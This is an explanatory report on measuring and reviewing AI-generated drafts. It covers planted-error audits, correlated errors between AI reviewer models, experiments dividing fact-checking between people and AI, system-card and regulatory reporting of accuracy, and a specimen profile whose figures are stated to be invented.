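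Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, caught an average of 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to cross-check numbers, figures and claims raised that to 22.2%. Detection rates varied widely between kinds of error. Without the extra instruction, Pixtral-Large caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model caught any of the reversed trends.

All the errors Alharbi tested were false statements, so the results don't show how well the models notice omissions. An audit needs to include both kinds of error. Planting an omission takes more care, because the deleted fact may still appear elsewhere in the draft, as often happened in the clinical notes. Someone who did not plant the omission should confirm that the fact is gone and that it belonged there.

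Reviewers should also receive unaltered drafts, so that the audit shows how many correct items they strike out. The work should otherwise be as close to normal as possible, because reviewers may become more careful than usual if every second draft contains an error. However, a deployer would need 4,000 drafts to plant 100 errors of each kind at a realistic rate of one per 20 drafts. With 100 errors, a measured catch rate of 50% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, and with 20 errors only to within about 22. A busy organisation could spread an audit over several months of routine work, provided it removes every planted error before anyone acts on the draft.

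### Errors that the reviewer shares

An audit that uses planted errors may overstate the catch rate, and a larger sample won't fix this. A model's own mistakes are plausible by its own standards, and they may look plausible to its reviewer too. Mistakes that someone else planted may be easier to spot.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

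share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%. If the less accurate model also makes every mistake the more accurate one makes, the figure is 5%, the same as using the more accurate model alone.

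Real models share many errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With an average correlation of 0.56, the three provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, by a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that correlation was higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge that scores options instead of writing text.

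Choosing a reviewer from another developer is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The reviewer's accuracy mattered about as much as its independence.

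Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reported a more encouraging result. The test used 150 errors, including missing functions, planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also could not verify that the records of Claude's reviews were unedited. And because the errors were planted, they may not have included the ones that the two models would share.

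Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller or larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check can't detect a consistent mistake, such as both models accepting only the wrong claim.

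People have a related problem when they combine their own judgement with an AI's. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The radiologists treated the AI's assessment as new evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate.

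A deployer can check for shared errors by testing how many mistakes the usual reviewer catches among those found in other ways, such as through complaints or a fresh reading of the source. If the reviewer catches a much smaller proportion of these than of the planted errors, the planted errors were too easy.

### Deciding who handles each case

A deployer can compare three arrangements for each group of cases. The AI can act alone, and the only drawback is the harm its errors cause. A person can review the AI's output, which takes time but removes some errors. Or a person can do the work without seeing the output, which takes longest but avoids automation bias. To choose, the deployer needs to know how often people, as well as the AI, make omissions and fabrications.

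The burden of a check includes the time to open the source, any delay, and the harm from rejecting correct items. Teams can estimate the relative harm of each kind of mistake from past incidents, such as by comparing the hours spent on repairs. Where there are no records, managers can say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Calculating the break-even point first is useful because a rough estimate is often enough.

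In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested a method for dividing such work. Nonprofessional participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the internet and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true, adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

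In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one, which showed how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, then tested them on new participants, who judged 80,000 statements in total.

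| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of only three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

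Having a person review every statement was less accurate than using the AI alone. The best arrangement was to have people review only the uncertain statements. For every 1,000 statements, this produced 16 more right answers than the AI alone and took about five and a half hours of work, or 21 minutes per additional right answer. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made almost no difference.

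The participants gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, Moehring attributes the problem mainly to doctors giving the AI too little weight, so a deployer can't assume that one group of reviewers will behave like another.

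The researchers then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, assuming that people would respond to a given probability as before. The AI alone would be right on 86.4% of statements. The best division of statements between the AI and people would still send 13.9% to people, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability and letting them decide every case would lower accuracy to 83.0%. With better models, having people review every case can therefore reduce accuracy, even if people are still slightly better on a small group of cases.

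These boundaries come from maximising plain accuracy, which treats both errors as equally bad. If approving a false statement did four times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the AI should approve a statement on its own only when the probability that it is true is above 80%. Many of the statements the AI approved in the experiment had probabilities between 69 and 80%, so it could no longer approve them on its own. Whether people should handle them would depend on how often people wrongly approve and wrongly reject such statements, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. The researchers' method can accommodate other goals, but a deployer would have to measure performance against the new goal.

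### What developers and regulators require

Developers publish some of the necessary figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 lists right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, the company used three sets of factual questions without search and checked for important omissions in an automated audit of behaviour. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 cover incorrect claims and major errors in responses to prompts that imitated real conversations.

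Such results help narrow the choice of model, but they can't replace a test on the deployer's task. A fact missing from a long summary is harder to notice than a declined trivia question. Headline rankings can also mislead. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Omniscience's net score but 15th when models were ranked by how rarely they gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

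Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. It does not name the metrics or require separate rates for omissions and fabrications, so a provider could declare a single figure that combines the two without stating how much weight each gets.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests is more specific. It recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity together, with confidence intervals, which covers both false negatives and false positives. When no reliable reference standard exists, it recommends reporting agreement on positive and negative results separately. But the guidance is not binding, and it deals with tests that return a positive or negative result. It does not cover how to count facts missing from a generated note, or what denominator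 to use for invented ones.

### A specimen profile

The following profile describes system C from the earlier example. All the figures are invented. The cautious prompt tells the system to list an item only if someone clearly agreed to do it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | List the action items agreed in a recorded project meeting, for the chair to correct and circulate |
| System | System C, version 2.1, medium effort, no search, tested in November 2026 |
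| Test set | 200 meetings drawn at random from six months of recordings; 1,000 action items; 30 meetings with none |
| Unit | One action with its owner and deadline; a wrong owner or deadline counts as one omission and one fabrication |
| Serious item | One that involves a customer or a legal deadline; 200 of the 1,000 |
| Answer key | Two people listed the items from the recordings without seeing any drafts; a third settled disagreements |
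| Judging | People compared every draft with the key; no LLM judge |
| Review | Chairs caught 80 of 100 planted fabrications (71–87%) and 40 of 100 planted omissions (31–50%), and struck out 2% of correct items |
| Costs | 30 minutes per omission, 6 per fabrication, half a minute to check each listed item |
| Valid until | The model, prompt or type of meeting changes |

The ranges below are 95% intervals, calculated by resampling whole meetings.

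| Result | Thorough prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions, as a share of 1,000 items | 10% (7–13%) | 22% (18–26%) |
| Serious omissions | 12 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Fabrications, as a share of listed items | 450 of 1,350, or 33% (29–38%) | 120 of 900, or 13% (10–17%) |
| Serious fabrications | 30 | 8 |
| Meetings without action items for which the draft listed one | 12 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
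| Omissions left after review | 78 | 148 |
| Fabrications left after review | 90 | 24 |
| Total cost per meeting, including review | 18 minutes | 25 minutes |

Given these times, the thorough prompt is better. With the same catch rates, it would remain better until an uncaught fabrication took up about 28 minutes, nearly as long as an omission. If the chairs stopped reviewing the drafts before circulating them, the cautious prompt would be better once a fabrication took up more than about 11 minutes.
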